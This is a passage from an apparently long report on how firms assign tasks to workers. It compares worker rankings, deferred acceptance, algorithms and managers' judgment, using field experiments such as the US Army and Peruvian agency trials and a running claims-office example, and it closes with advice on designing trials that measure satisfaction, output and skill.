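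Each method did well on the measure it was built to maximise, so the sizes of the gaps are more informative than their direction. The 33% is also a gap in the company's own score. Nobody worked in the firm-chosen matches, so their actual output is unknown. The score does seem to reflect performance to some extent, because a one-standard-deviation increase went with a 30-point rise in the percentage of required skills that the worker performed well, but those skill ratings were subjective. The 33% also depends on where the scale starts. If a match that scores 0 still produces something useful, the firm's matches are less than 33% better than random ones.

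Part of the gap arises because strong workers and strong managers tended to choose each other, while the company's score was higher when they were spread out. A good manager can do more for a weak worker than for one who would succeed anyway. If everyone had ranked the others purely by their own match quality, deferred acceptance would have scored 24% above random. Reaching 33% would have required some people to accept a worse match so that the company as a whole did better.

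Workers also preferred jobs that used skills they wanted to improve but weren't yet good at. Most were general skills, such as Python programming, that other employers would also value. The score was higher when workers already had the skills a job needed, so a year of learning on the job counted as a poor match, although the company might benefit from that learning later if the worker stayed.

The model's simple formula implies that the company should have chosen the matches itself. Those matches score 0.80, which is 27% higher than the 0.63 from rankings, so rankings would have to raise retention by 27% to make up the difference. That is impossible if four in five people would stay anyway, and the company's retention was already high for its industry. But the formula leaves out the cost of hiring a replacement, which was one reason the company set up the market. Cowgill and colleagues don't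 consider either method a mistake at this company.

### A randomised trial in the US Army

Davis, Greenberg and Jones (2023), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Deferred Acceptance*, report what happened to US Army officers after they started new jobs. The Army moves thousands of officers to new posts each year. In 2019 it divided 9,577 of them into 115 markets by rank and occupation, and randomly chose which markets would use deferred acceptance. In the others, staff called career managers matched officers to posts by hand, considering the preferences of both officers and units.

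Deferred acceptance reduced the share of officers who left in the first year by 1.1 percentage points, or about a sixth. By the second year the difference had shrunk to 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. On average, the procedure had no effect on performance ratings or promotions. NBER's *An Experimental Evaluation of a Matching Market Mechanism*, a summary of the project, reports a significant improvement in satisfaction. The career managers had fewer matches to change by hand, and the Army now uses the procedure in all its internal markets.

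The software company's figures suggest that rankings could reduce output a lot, while the Army found no loss in performance. The two results are compatible because they compare rankings with different alternatives. The Army's career managers were already trying to give officers what they wanted, and did not choose matches to maximise a score. A firm whose supervisors already consult their staff should therefore expect smaller changes from introducing rankings than one whose software assigns tasks based only on output.

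Officers and units also made agreements in advance. In both groups of markets, about 45% of matches were between an officer and a unit that had ranked each other first, far more than the researchers would expect without coordination. Only 69% of officers said they had reported their top choice truthfully, although honesty was their best strategy in the markets with deferred acceptance. Davis and colleagues note that an officer can gain by misreporting if a unit will change its own ranking in return. Handlers can't make such deals when software ranks them by output.

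### When people can simply pick

Ranking every task takes time, so some firms let workers pick their tasks instead. In *Division of Labor Through Self-Selection*, Raveendran, Puranam and Warglien (2021) simulated 50 workers and 50 tasks to find out when this works. In one version, a manager gives each worker the unfilled task that suits them best. In the other, each worker takes the task they are best at, even if somebody else is already doing it. The simulation leaves out any gain in motivation, so it tests only how well workers are matched to tasks.

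Letting workers pick their tasks produced more only when workers were very good at a few tasks and poor at the rest, the tasks didn't depend on each other, and nobody could predict when each worker would become free. Under those conditions, a manager who fills every task immediately may assign one just before the best person for it becomes free. But picking left about 36% of tasks undone, and about a quarter had more than one person on them.

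The claims office meets few of these conditions. Its eight handlers arrive in the morning and can all do the same three kinds of work, so software with access to the whole day's claims should assign them better than the handlers would by picking. But much of the harm in the simulation came from workers crowding onto the same tasks, which software can prevent by removing a claim from the list once someone takes it. When the simulated workers preferred less crowded tasks, letting them pick worked at least as well as having a manager assign tasks, however specialised the workers were, as long as they became free one at a time.

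Raveendran and colleagues also assume that people prefer what they are best at. But Ben likes task 2 best and produces most on task 1. A firm whose staff resemble Ben will lose more output from free choice than the simulation suggests.

### Shortlists, points and vetoes

A firm can also let workers make part of the choice. The table shows the results of several methods for Ana, Ben and Cem. In two of the methods, the workers pick one at a time in random order, so the figures for those two are averages over all six orders.

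| Method | Output | Ana's satisfaction | Ben's satisfaction | Cem's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software maximises output | 22 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Deferred acceptance | 21 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Picking in random order | 20.7 | 7 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Picking in random order from shortlists | 21 | 7.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| One veto each | 21 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

**Picking in random order** is the easiest method to explain. It produces slightly less output than deferred acceptance and gives Cem a better average, mostly by making Ben's worse. Cowgill and colleagues calculated that at the software company it would have given workers matches they ranked about as highly as those from deferred acceptance, with the same average score. Most workers would have got their first choice under either method.

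**Shortlists** limit how much output the firm can lose. In the example, the software removes any option that would push total output below 21. If Ben picks first and takes task 2, Cem can't have task 1, because output would fall to 19. Cem's shortlist contains only task 3, so he has no choice. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems at work should be designed with motivation in mind, because a system that makes a task feel less meaningful can also reduce performance in the long run. A firm that uses shortlists should therefore check how often they contain only one option.

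The claims office could let each handler choose from the next three claims instead of showing only one. If everyone took the easiest, the hard claims would wait longest, so the software might assign any claim that two people had passed over.

The software company took a gentler approach by putting a coloured icon beside each possible match to show its score, which people were free to ignore. The scores were still only very weakly related to whom people ranked first. A firm that needs certain matches will probably have to do more than recommend them.

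**Bidding with points** can account for how strongly people feel, which a ranking can't. Ben and Cem rank the tasks in the same order, but Ben rates his favourite 7 and his least favourite 2, while Cem rates them 6 and 4. If each worker divided 100 points in proportion to their ratings, Ben would bid 54 for task 2 and Cem would bid 40. Ben would win the task, which seems right. But Cem could guess the others' bids and put 60 points on task 2. He would then win it, Ana would still outbid Ben for task 1, and Ben would get his least favourite task because he bid according to his true ratings.

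Points may work better over several weeks. The firm could add points to a task nobody wants until someone takes it, and let that person spend them later on a task they like. The points would work like the extra pay for the queue job, and people would have a reason to save them for the tasks they want most.

**Vetoes** let people avoid their worst task without ranking the rest. Ana would veto task 2, and Ben and Cem would both veto task 3. The software would then have to give task 3 to Ana and would choose 3-1-2, which produces 21. Nobody would get their least favourite task, but Ana would lose her favourite because the other two vetoed task 3. If she had vetoed it too, nobody could have done it. The firm therefore needs a limit, such as one veto a month, and a rule for when everyone vetoes the same task.

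Managers can also have a limited veto. In the Army trial, career managers reviewed the matches from deferred acceptance to check that officers were qualified, and changed about 5% to 10% of the matches. If managers changed half, workers would have little reason to rank their choices carefully.

### When the popular tasks run out

None of these methods creates more of the work people want. With separate queues, the claims office needs four people to judge damage. If all eight handlers rank that job first, the choice of method affects only which four don't get it.

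If the software ranks handlers by output, the newest ones will usually miss out. They then get no practice at judging damage, so they may still be at the bottom of the ranking a year later. If the rule is first come, first served, people who start late because they take a child to school will miss out. A lottery treats everyone alike on a given day, though an unlucky handler could still lose several times in a row. The office can prevent this by giving people who miss out priority in the next draw.

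Giving the best workers first pick can raise productivity. Davis and colleagues describe an experiment with property tax inspectors in which better performers chose their postings first, and productivity rose a lot because people worked harder to get a good posting. This is fair only if the measure of performance accounts for how difficult each person's work is, which units per hour did not do in the British retailer's warehouse.

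Another approach is to share out the unpopular work before anyone chooses. At Buurtzorg, a Dutch home-care organisation, teams of about a dozen nurses decide among themselves who does what. Few volunteered for administration, so Buurtzorg set up procedures to divide it fairly. Open-source software projects, whose contributors choose what to work on, often have no such arrangement, and Raveendran and colleagues note that the core developers tend to end up with the tasks nobody else picked. The World Economic Forum's *What happens when employees choose their own work?* (2022) suggests encouraging people to pick the task where they would add the most, even if they are better at one a colleague already has. This helps the firm, but it disadvantages the most cooperative people unless someone keeps a tally.

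The claims office could avoid most of the competition by giving every handler seven whole claims. Each handler would then spend half the day judging damage, and could choose which claim to open first without limiting the other handlers' choices.

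## Keeping managers' judgment and explaining assignments

Even if every handler gets seven whole claims, somebody still has to decide which seven. In many offices a team leader does this, knowing that one handler is patient with angry customers and another has just come back from sick leave. Software can make the same decision in seconds, but only from what the firm has recorded. Workers may also react differently to the same claim depending on whether they think a person or a program assigned it.

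### Managers and an optimiser in Peru

The most direct test took place at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where legal analysts establish whether firms broke the rules and propose fines. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment there from the second half of 2023. The agency had a large backlog, and unfinished cases expire nine months after it notifies a firm of the charges, or twelve if it extends the deadline. Team leaders had always assigned the cases, often unevenly. The agency hoped that an algorithm would distribute them more equally and let fewer expire.

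The algorithm worked in four steps:

1. It split each sector's cases at random, and as evenly as possible, among the analysts who covered that sector, with the cases closest to expiry first. It did this 100 times.
2. In each of the 100 versions, it picked the most valuable set of cases that each analyst would have time for. This is called a knapsack problem, because it resembles packing a bag of limited size.
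3. It worked out dates for every stage of a case, using standard times for the sector and the case's complexity.
4. It selected the version in which the most cases would finish by the end of the year.

The experiment covered 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. Analysts were randomly chosen to get their cases from either the algorithm or managers. The algorithm first made a list for every analyst, to keep the comparison fair. The agency then erased the lists for the managers' group and asked the managers to assign those cases as they saw fit.

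A second random draw decided which cases showed a suggested completion date. Dates appeared on 35% of the cases that managers assigned. In the algorithm's group, 34 analysts saw dates on all their cases and 22 saw them on half.

| | Managers assigned | Algorithm assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 39 | 56 |
| Cases | 572 | 833 |
| Cases closed by the end of 2023 | 44.1% | 37.8% |
| Extra chance that an experienced analyst's case was complex | 15 points | 3 points |
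| Gain from a suggested date, within one analyst's list | 5.3 points | 0.5 points |

After allowing for differences in sectors, cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm reduced the share of cases closed on time by 5.0 percentage points. Overall, analysts closed 40.4% of cases on time. For the 833 cases the algorithm assigned, the estimated reduction means about 42 fewer were closed by the end of the year. The researchers had preregistered the opposite prediction.

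The estimate is uncertain. When the researchers reshuffled the analysts between the two groups 1,000 times, chance alone produced an effect at least this large about 7% of the time. When they adjusted only for sector, the effect was 4.3 points and they could not distinguish it from zero. The managers also had 39 analysts to consider instead of 95, so they may have chosen more carefully than they normally would.

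Greater speed does not seem to have lowered quality. Among the cases that analysts finished, fines and appeals were about the same in both groups.

### What the managers knew

The managers tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts. An analyst with more than about five years of legal experience was 15 percentage points more likely than a less experienced colleague to have a complex case on the list. Under the algorithm, the difference was 3 points, which could be due to chance.

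Most of the lost output was in those complex cases, where the algorithm's analysts were about 9.5 points behind, compared with less than one point on simple cases. This breakdown is less certain than the overall result, because a similar analysis with slightly different adjustments gives a smaller extra loss on complex cases, which could be due to chance.

Ferreira and Cermeño León conclude that managers hold private knowledge that an algorithm can't easily copy, such as who writes well and who is reliable under time pressure. That is plausible, but the part of the matching that they could measure depended on case complexity and analysts' years of experience, both of which were in the agency's records. The algorithm used complexity to estimate how long each case would take but assumed that every analyst would take the same time. It also produced its lists in June, before the agency had hired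 34 of the analysts, so about a third of the original 104 lists were not made for a specific analyst.

The experiment is therefore better evidence against ignoring skill than against using an algorithm. Duckworth and colleagues' model for financial analysts includes each person's efficiency at each type of task, and the Peruvian agency could have done something similar. Its algorithm would still have lacked whatever the managers had learned from working with people every day. Nobody has compared those managers with an algorithm that takes experience into account, so we don't know how much that knowledge matters.

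The experiment also can't show which method the analysts preferred. Ferreira and Cermeño León suggest that more equal workloads may improve satisfaction and make the process seem fairer, but all their data come from administrative records, and nobody asked the analysts for their views.

They did check whether equal workloads helped output. If unequal caseloads had been damaging morale, the algorithm should have done relatively better in the teams with the most unequal caseloads, but it did not. Teams with above-average inequality closed a larger share of their cases on time, by about 17 percentage points, perhaps because their leaders gave more work to the people who could get through it.

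That may be efficient, but it is hard on the quickest analysts. The running tally that Bae and a co-author suggest for extra chores would also help here.

### Suggesting a date

The suggested dates, which analysts were free to ignore, raised timely completion by 4.4 percentage points, or about four more cases on time for every 100 that showed a date. This estimate is about as uncertain as the one for the algorithm, but a date is very easy to add and takes no decisions away from anyone.

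The gain appeared mainly where managers had assigned the cases. Ferreira and Cermeño León take this to mean that software helps more when it supports managers than when it replaces them. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the difference between 5.3 and 0.5 points is small enough to be due to chance.

Dates may also just shift effort between cases, since an analyst who does the dated cases first could finish more of those and fewer of the others. In the managers' group, analysts with a larger share of dated cases finished more cases in total, which suggests a real gain. But the managers chose who got the dated cases and may have given them to their better analysts.

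The claims office could put "aim for Thursday" next to a claim and let the handler choose the order of her work. This would leave her more autonomy than a queue that shows one claim at a time, as long as nobody counts missed target days against her in her appraisal.

### The same work from a person or a machine

An earlier experiment appeared to find the opposite. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) studied a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba for 15 days (described in UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*). Fifty hourly workers collected goods from the shelves, following lists of about 20 items. Half got each list by scanning a bar code, and half got it from a person.

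According to Olin Blog, published by the business school at Washington University in St. Louis, the person who seemed to assign one group's work had no say in it and secretly followed the same algorithm used for the other group. Both groups therefore got equally difficult work, and the difference was in who seemed to be deciding.

Workers who thought an algorithm was deciding were 17.9% more productive, or 15.6% after the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics, the time of day and the workload. These workers also rated the process as fairer by 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations, so a typical worker in this group gave it a higher fairness rating than roughly 83% of the other group did. The effects lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with different warehouse workers had similar results. UCLA Anderson Review adds that productivity rose most among the workers who cared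 most about fairness.

In the claims office, a gain of 15.6% would mean closing nearly nine more claims a day without changing who does what. But that gain can't be counted on. The experiment had only fifty workers, who had previously taken printed lists from a pile on a table. When a person started handing out the work, they may have suspected favouritism. The experiment compared the scanner with that person, so the results don't establish that the scanner was better than the pile.

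The reason for the effect also limits where it will apply. Dicaire explains in *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, an article for McGill University, that workers responded to their belief that the algorithm was fair, whether or not it was fairer. The warehouse workers' lists of 20 items were much alike, and the workers mostly wanted equal treatment. A claims handler who is good with bereaved families may prefer to have cases assigned by a manager who knows this.

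The two experiments' results are compatible. In Peru the algorithm changed which cases people got, while the Alibaba experiment changed only who appeared to have chosen the work. An algorithm could make people work harder because they trust it, yet reduce the firm's output by giving them the wrong work. The Peruvian result already includes any such boost, and the overall effect was still negative.

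Fairness and job satisfaction tend to go together, but they are not the same. In *Analyzing the Perceived Procedural Fairness of Managerial Algorithms*, Jabagi, Croteau and colleagues (2024) surveyed 435 Uber drivers and found that those who thought drivers were matched to trips fairly were more satisfied with the job. This may be only because satisfied drivers judge everything more kindly.

### When workers don't object

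Later studies of algorithmic management are less encouraging. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Workers with an AI manager and workers with a human one did not differ significantly in performance, motivation or perceived fairness. The review also covers five studies, some using a manager built on the language model GPT-3, in which people under algorithmic management felt lower in status and reported more negative emotions. The Alibaba result may therefore be specific to the warehouse setting.

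For *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built a workplace inside the video game Minecraft, where 382 people did repeated production tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or a combination of the two. The AI manager gave lower performance ratings and reduced pay by 40%. People's motivation and sense of fairness did not suffer, because they reacted less emotionally to a poor rating from an AI than to one from a person. Dong and colleagues warn that this could permit "silent exploitation", since workers' anger normally helps restrain managers.

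Their AI rated people's work but did not assign it. If the finding also holds for assignments, a handler who gets the worst claims from software may complain less than one who gets them from a supervisor. A drop in complaints after a firm installs allocation software would then be weak evidence that the allocation is fair. The firm would have to check what work people got, such as each handler's share of distressing claims over the past month.

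Workers also stop presuming that a machine is fair if they think people are behind its decisions. In *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig workers in India, many workers believed that the app only carried out human decisions, and even mentioned "a team in Bangalore". They did not think the app allocated work or pay fairly. The platform might count any task within five kilometres as fair, or record a late start after a five-minute delay, but the workers judged these cases differently.

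The workers had a point, because people chose the five-kilometre limit, even if a program can apply it impartially to everyone. People also chose the weight on satisfaction in the claims office's formula. A firm that presents such choices as the work of a neutral machine might get some extra effort for a while, but it would probably lose more trust than it gained once its staff found out.

### Work that an AI passes on

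The work people are assigned can also improve their satisfaction. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a short online experiment in which 196 people identified the objects in 20 blurry pictures. An AI model had learned to do the task and to predict when a person would get a picture right. It passed a picture on whenever a person seemed more likely than the model to succeed.

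One group knew that the AI had passed these pictures on to them. A second group received the same kind of pictures without knowing this, and a third received randomly chosen pictures.

| | Correct answers | Task satisfaction (1 to 5) | Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passed pictures on, people knew | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| AI passed pictures on, people didn't know | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
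| Random pictures | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

People did better and were more satisfied when they got pictures that suited them. Knowing that an AI had chosen the pictures made no significant difference, unlike in the warehouse. That may be because they had no colleagues who might be getting easier pictures and no human boss to compare the AI with.

Hemmer and colleagues attribute the rise in satisfaction to confidence. Nobody told the participants how they were doing, so they must have judged their performance by how easy the pictures felt. One of the three satisfaction questions also asked how satisfied people were with their own performance, so a link with confidence is likely. The experiment took about ten minutes, so it is only an early sign that well-matched work feels better and can't show what happens after months of such work.

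People and the AI together also got more pictures right, 80.0% compared with the 75.8% the AI would have got alone. These figures and the AI's 60% accuracy on the pictures it passed on imply that people handled only about one picture in six. A firm that used this method on a fixed amount of work would leave its staff with much less to do.

The result also depends on why the AI passes something on. These pictures were hard for the AI and fairly easy for people. If the claims software passes on the claims that everyone finds hard, handlers will probably feel less capable. The office could check whether this is happening by comparing handlers' error rates on the claims the software passes to them with their error rates on a random sample of claims.

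### Advice for delivery riders

Software can also recommend work and let the worker decide. Chan, Kyung and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?*, a randomised field experiment with one of Asia's largest unions of delivery riders. In a summary with the same title, Kyung explains that some riders had to take the order the algorithm gave them, some chose from a list an AI recommended, and some worked without any algorithm.

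Riders who chose from the list took longer over deliveries than those who had no choice, but earned more profit. They also reported more autonomy and a stronger sense of being good at the job than either of the other groups. Surprisingly, they felt more autonomous than riders with no algorithm, perhaps because a short list of sensible options feels freer than a long one they have to search in traffic.

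This is an early result, and the benefits to riders are clearer than the benefits to the platform. Customers want their food hot, so the platform may lose orders if deliveries are slower. Riders who can choose will also leave unprofitable trips to others, a problem that arises whenever workers pick their own tasks.

Advice that workers can ignore may suit experienced workers better than new ones. Jiang and Sinchaisri's *Learning on the Go* analysed more than a million gig-work orders and found that newcomers relied heavily on the algorithm's recommendations, while experienced workers tended to follow their own strategies. The claims office could suggest a full order of work to a new handler, then gradually let the handler choose which claims to take.

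### When managers should overrule the software

A firm can let software assign work and let managers change the assignments. Ferreira and Cermeño León recommend testing this arrangement, which their experiment did not include. *Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight* (Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr, 2025) compares human management, algorithmic management, and algorithmic management with a human overseer in a laboratory-style experiment. Its preliminary findings suggest that an overseer can improve both the decisions and workers' trust.

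Evidence from shops also supports giving managers some freedom. *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (Kwon, 2024) examines how managers can raise productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. Gallino and Apaolaza (2026) analysed 280 million shifts at 20 American retail chains and found that what makes people stay, such as predictable hours or less tiring shifts, varies between locations and groups of employees. They therefore argue that local managers should be able to adapt schedules.

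But managers often overrule software when they shouldn't. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who decide whether to release people on bail. When the judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation, 90% did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. Predicting how a stranger will behave on bail is harder than judging whether a colleague of three years can handle a difficult claim, so team leaders may do better than judges, but they still need to show that they do.

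Managers also have their own reasons for overriding an algorithm. BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which managers could depart from an algorithm's performance ratings. They did so to protect their relationships with staff, which brought back the bias the algorithm was supposed to remove. A team leader who can reassign claims might similarly spare whoever complains the loudest. Some overrides are overreactions to a mistake. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) found in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* that managers made larger changes after a bad forecast if they thought it came from AI, even when it was no worse than a conventional one.

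A manager has to be right fairly often for overrides to pay. Suppose that moving a claim to a better-suited handler saves 20 minutes, moving it to a worse one wastes 20, and each move takes four minutes of the manager's time. The office breaks even when

20 × share of good moves − 20 × share of bad moves = 4

so 60% of the moves have to be good. A manager who is right half the time loses the office four minutes with every override.

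Managers don't need to be right as often when the software has little data. If a handler is new and the software has no record of her work, a good move might save 40 minutes, and the manager would need to be right only 40% of the time. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* covers managers who adjust a model's advice about what shops should stock. It likewise reports that their judgment helps most when the model has little past data or conditions are uncertain. Their judgment made decisions worse when they went along with the preferences of independent shop owners and left out products that would probably have sold.

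The claims office could therefore let its team leader overrule any assignment but ask for a short reason, such as "new to flood claims" or "knows this customer". The reasons would show what the software is missing. If "new to flood claims" keeps coming up, the office can add flood experience to the formula, and the team leader can stop correcting those assignments by hand. To find out whether the overrides save time, the office could apply a random half of them for a month and compare the results.

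An override can be justified even when it doesn't save time. A handler whose own house has just flooded shouldn't have to judge flood damage that week, even if she is the fastest at it. She may also not want the reason stored in a database. The office should allow such overrides without counting them as mistakes, and record no more than "personal" as the reason.

Asking the team leader to approve all 56 assignments every day would be a poor substitute. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people who oversee a very good AI have less reason to pay attention and may follow it without thinking. Bainbridge raised the same problem about operators who monitor automation, and here it would affect the manager. The team leader would do more good by closely reviewing the five or six assignments where the software is least certain, and any that a handler has questioned.

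### What to tell workers about an assignment

A handler can only question an assignment sensibly if she knows the reason for it. The experiments in Peru, at Alibaba, with the riders and with the blurry pictures varied who chose the work, or whether people knew who had chosen it, but none varied whether people got a reason. The case for explanations therefore depends more on argument than on measured gains in satisfaction or output.

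General statements about fairness probably won't satisfy people. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025) tested algorithms designed to balance fairness and efficiency when assigning team tasks. The most capable members seemed to feel unfairly treated when allocations evened out capabilities across the team, and participants appeared to judge fairness only from their own position. Telling a fast handler that the workload is equal across the office won't help if she thinks she deserves better than an equal share.

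A useful explanation deals with the person's own assignment. Cem, who wanted task 2 and got task 3, could read that his estimated output on task 2 is 6, that the task went to someone with a higher estimate, and that he will have priority for it next week. He can then check the estimate and, if it comes from a week when he was also covering the phones, ask the firm to correct it. He doesn't need to see Ben's record, which Ben may prefer to keep private.

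The explanation should also separate what the software calculated, such as the estimate of 6, from what people decided, such as the rule that output comes before preference. Cem should know which manager is responsible for that rule and how to object. Employees may have a legal right to have a person review some decisions, but a firm also has reason to offer this for ordinary assignments, because Cem may know something about his work that neither the software nor his manager does.

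Complicated rules are harder to explain this way. If a genetic algorithm multiplies ten analysts' scores together, the team leader can't give any one of them a simple reason for an assignment. The software could still show an analyst the effect of a swap, for example, that giving her the case she wanted would have left a colleague with an hour too much work. If nobody can produce even that comparison, staff will notice that their team leader is defending assignments she doesn't understand.

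## Testing the design, spotting harm and meeting legal duties

A firm can explain every assignment clearly and still give people worse jobs. To find out whether new allocation software improves jobs, the firm has to run it in some randomly chosen teams and not in others. If managers choose the teams, they may start with those already doing well, which would make the software look more effective than it is.

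Randomising individual handlers within one office would also mislead, because they share a pool of claims. If four of the eight handlers got the claims they preferred, the other four would get whatever was left. The trial would show a large gap in satisfaction even if the software had only moved unpleasant claims from one group to the other. A firm should therefore randomise whole teams or, if it has only a few, switch each team between the old and new systems in random order.

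### Choosing the outcomes first

Before the trial starts, the insurer should write down what it will measure:

- **Satisfaction:** the same short survey every month.
- **Output:** claims closed per hour worked, including hours outside the normal day.
- **Quality:** the share of claims that the office later has to reopen.
- **Quits:** everyone who leaves, with their last satisfaction score.
- **Skill:** how accurately handlers judge old claims without help from software.

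If the software has no effect and a firm tests five unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, the firm has a 23% chance of getting at least one false positive. Naming one main outcome in advance removes the temptation to report whichever came out best. Also registering a prediction, as the researchers in the Peruvian trial did, makes it harder to play down a disappointing result.

The firm should also decide how much output it is willing to lose. If the limit is 2% and the confidence interval for the change in output runs from a 5% fall to a 1% rise, the trial hasn't shown whether the loss is within the limit, even though the fall is not statistically significant.

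### How many workers a trial needs

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that a trial would detect a real effect of a given size four times out of five. With a 5% significance level and two equal groups, the number of workers needed is roughly

workers per arm = 15.7 / (effect in standard deviations)²

A trial needs about 392 workers in each arm to detect a rise in satisfaction of 0.2 standard deviations. With an effect this small, a typical worker with the new system would be more satisfied than about 58% of those without it.

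Randomising whole teams instead of individuals raises the number of workers needed, because people in one team share a manager and a workload, so they tend to give similar answers. The firm multiplies the number needed for individual randomisation by 1 + (team size − 1) × intra-team correlation. The correlation is the share of the variation in satisfaction that lies between teams. For teams of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each arm needs about 745 workers, or 75 teams.

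Few firms have 150 teams doing similar work, but about 12 teams per arm are enough to detect an effect as large as half a standard deviation. Quits are harder to study. Detecting the fall from 20% to 13.3% in the break-even example would take nearly 500 workers per arm for a year, even if the firm could randomise them individually.

Switching the same people between systems requires far fewer workers, because each person serves as their own comparison. If workers' scores under the two systems correlate at 0.6, about 157 people are enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, as long as teammates' responses to the change are unrelated. This works for satisfaction and output, but not for quits or skill, because a handler who has forgotten how to judge damage doesn't regain that skill when the month ends. With only eight handlers, the claims office could reliably detect only a change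 of about one standard deviation or more, so it should pool its results with other offices or treat its own trial as a check for serious harm.

### Running it past the first impressions

Early survey results can mislead, as Campion and McClelland's two-year follow-up showed, and output can take time to change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company that set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Output barely changed when the company announced the target and took ten months to double. A trial of an allocation system should therefore last at least six months, or a full year if it needs to measure how many workers quit.

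Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of software that advises people in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. Only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes as people get used to the advice. Wang and Baiocchi recommend trials in which some people have the software throughout, others never have it, and the rest gain or lose access at staggered times.

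In an invented example, the insurer tests software that suggests a value for the damage, and after six months measures how often handlers value damage correctly. Handlers who never had the software are right 80% of the time, those who have just received it 86%, those who have had it all along 84%, and those who have just lost it 74%.

| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Just received it, compared with never had it | +6 points |
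| Habituation | Had it all along, compared with just received it | −2 points |
| Global | Had it all along, compared with never had it | +4 points |
| Skilling | Just lost it, compared with never had it | −6 points |

An ordinary trial would detect the 4-point gain but not the 6-point loss of unaided skill. The insurer could test allocation software with the same design, using the survey and the skill test as outcomes.

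A trial also needs rules for stopping early. The insurer might agree to end the trial in any team where a handler's share of distressing claims doubles, or where reopened claims rise above a set level. Monthly averages can miss some kinds of harm, so the insurer needs to know what to look for.

### When freed time fills with more work

If a firm saves a handler five hours a week, she may still work as long as before, or longer. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan spent eight months observing a 200-person American technology company and did more than 40 interviews. In an interview with Laura Counts of UC Berkeley's business school, Ye describes employees who took on work that others used to do, sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, and kept several AI processes running at once, often without being asked.

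They enjoyed the work from moment to moment but felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on it. A firm that asks people how they feel only during a task could therefore miss the strain. Ye suggests protecting blocks of time for concentration and batching non-urgent updates.

Evidence from one company can't show how common this is. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used time diaries from about 124,000 Americans outside the technology sector, covering 2004 to 2023. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing its tasks with AI patents. After ChatGPT's release, moving from an occupation at the 25th percentile of exposure to one at the 75th was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week. That increase seems too large to attribute to ChatGPT alone, since the data end about a year after its release and measure exposure rather than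 use. The increase was largest where workers had little bargaining power.

At the software company, the average active developer proposed 44.3 code changes a month, up from 21.2. He and colleagues found that the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain linked to AI, so most of the increase came from something other than longer hours, though the company did not choose at random who used AI. *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds* (Tilo, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 6,000 office workers, in which 85% were doing more of at least one kind of work than a year earlier. The survey came from Jabra, which sells headsets, and had no comparison group.

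In a representative survey of Korean workers, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) found that generative AI reduced working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Workers who saved more time did not produce noticeably more, apparently because they took most of the saved time as leisure at work.

Whether workers can keep the time they save may depend on how they get their next task. A claims handler who gets seven claims for the day can take a longer break when she finishes early, but one whose software sends a new claim as soon as she closes the last can't. Warning signs are work outside normal hours, shorter gaps between tasks and more tasks per person.

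### When monitoring cancels the gain in autonomy

Allocation software has to record what each person is doing, and managers can use the same records to monitor staff. A claims handler who can choose her next claim may feel no freer than before if she knows that her manager sees how long each one takes.

Jiang and colleagues studied the shift to remote work in 2020, when many firms adopted monitoring software. Among jobs that people could do from home, hours rose more in those with greater exposure to AI monitoring, especially to tools that direct or evaluate workers. The study measured hours rather than autonomy, but it suggests that people respond to being watched by working longer.

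Two signs of the problem are that handlers don't rate their autonomy any higher despite having more options, and that they always take the claim at the top of the list. The insurer could test the cause by giving every team in the trial the same choices, but showing managers individual times for half the teams and only team totals for the rest.

### When skills fade or never form

The best-known evidence that people lose skills when AI helps them comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In procedures without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% during the three months after.

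The fall in detection is worrying, but it may not reflect a loss of skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections, including that the patients differed between the two periods and that two other measures of detection did not fall significantly.

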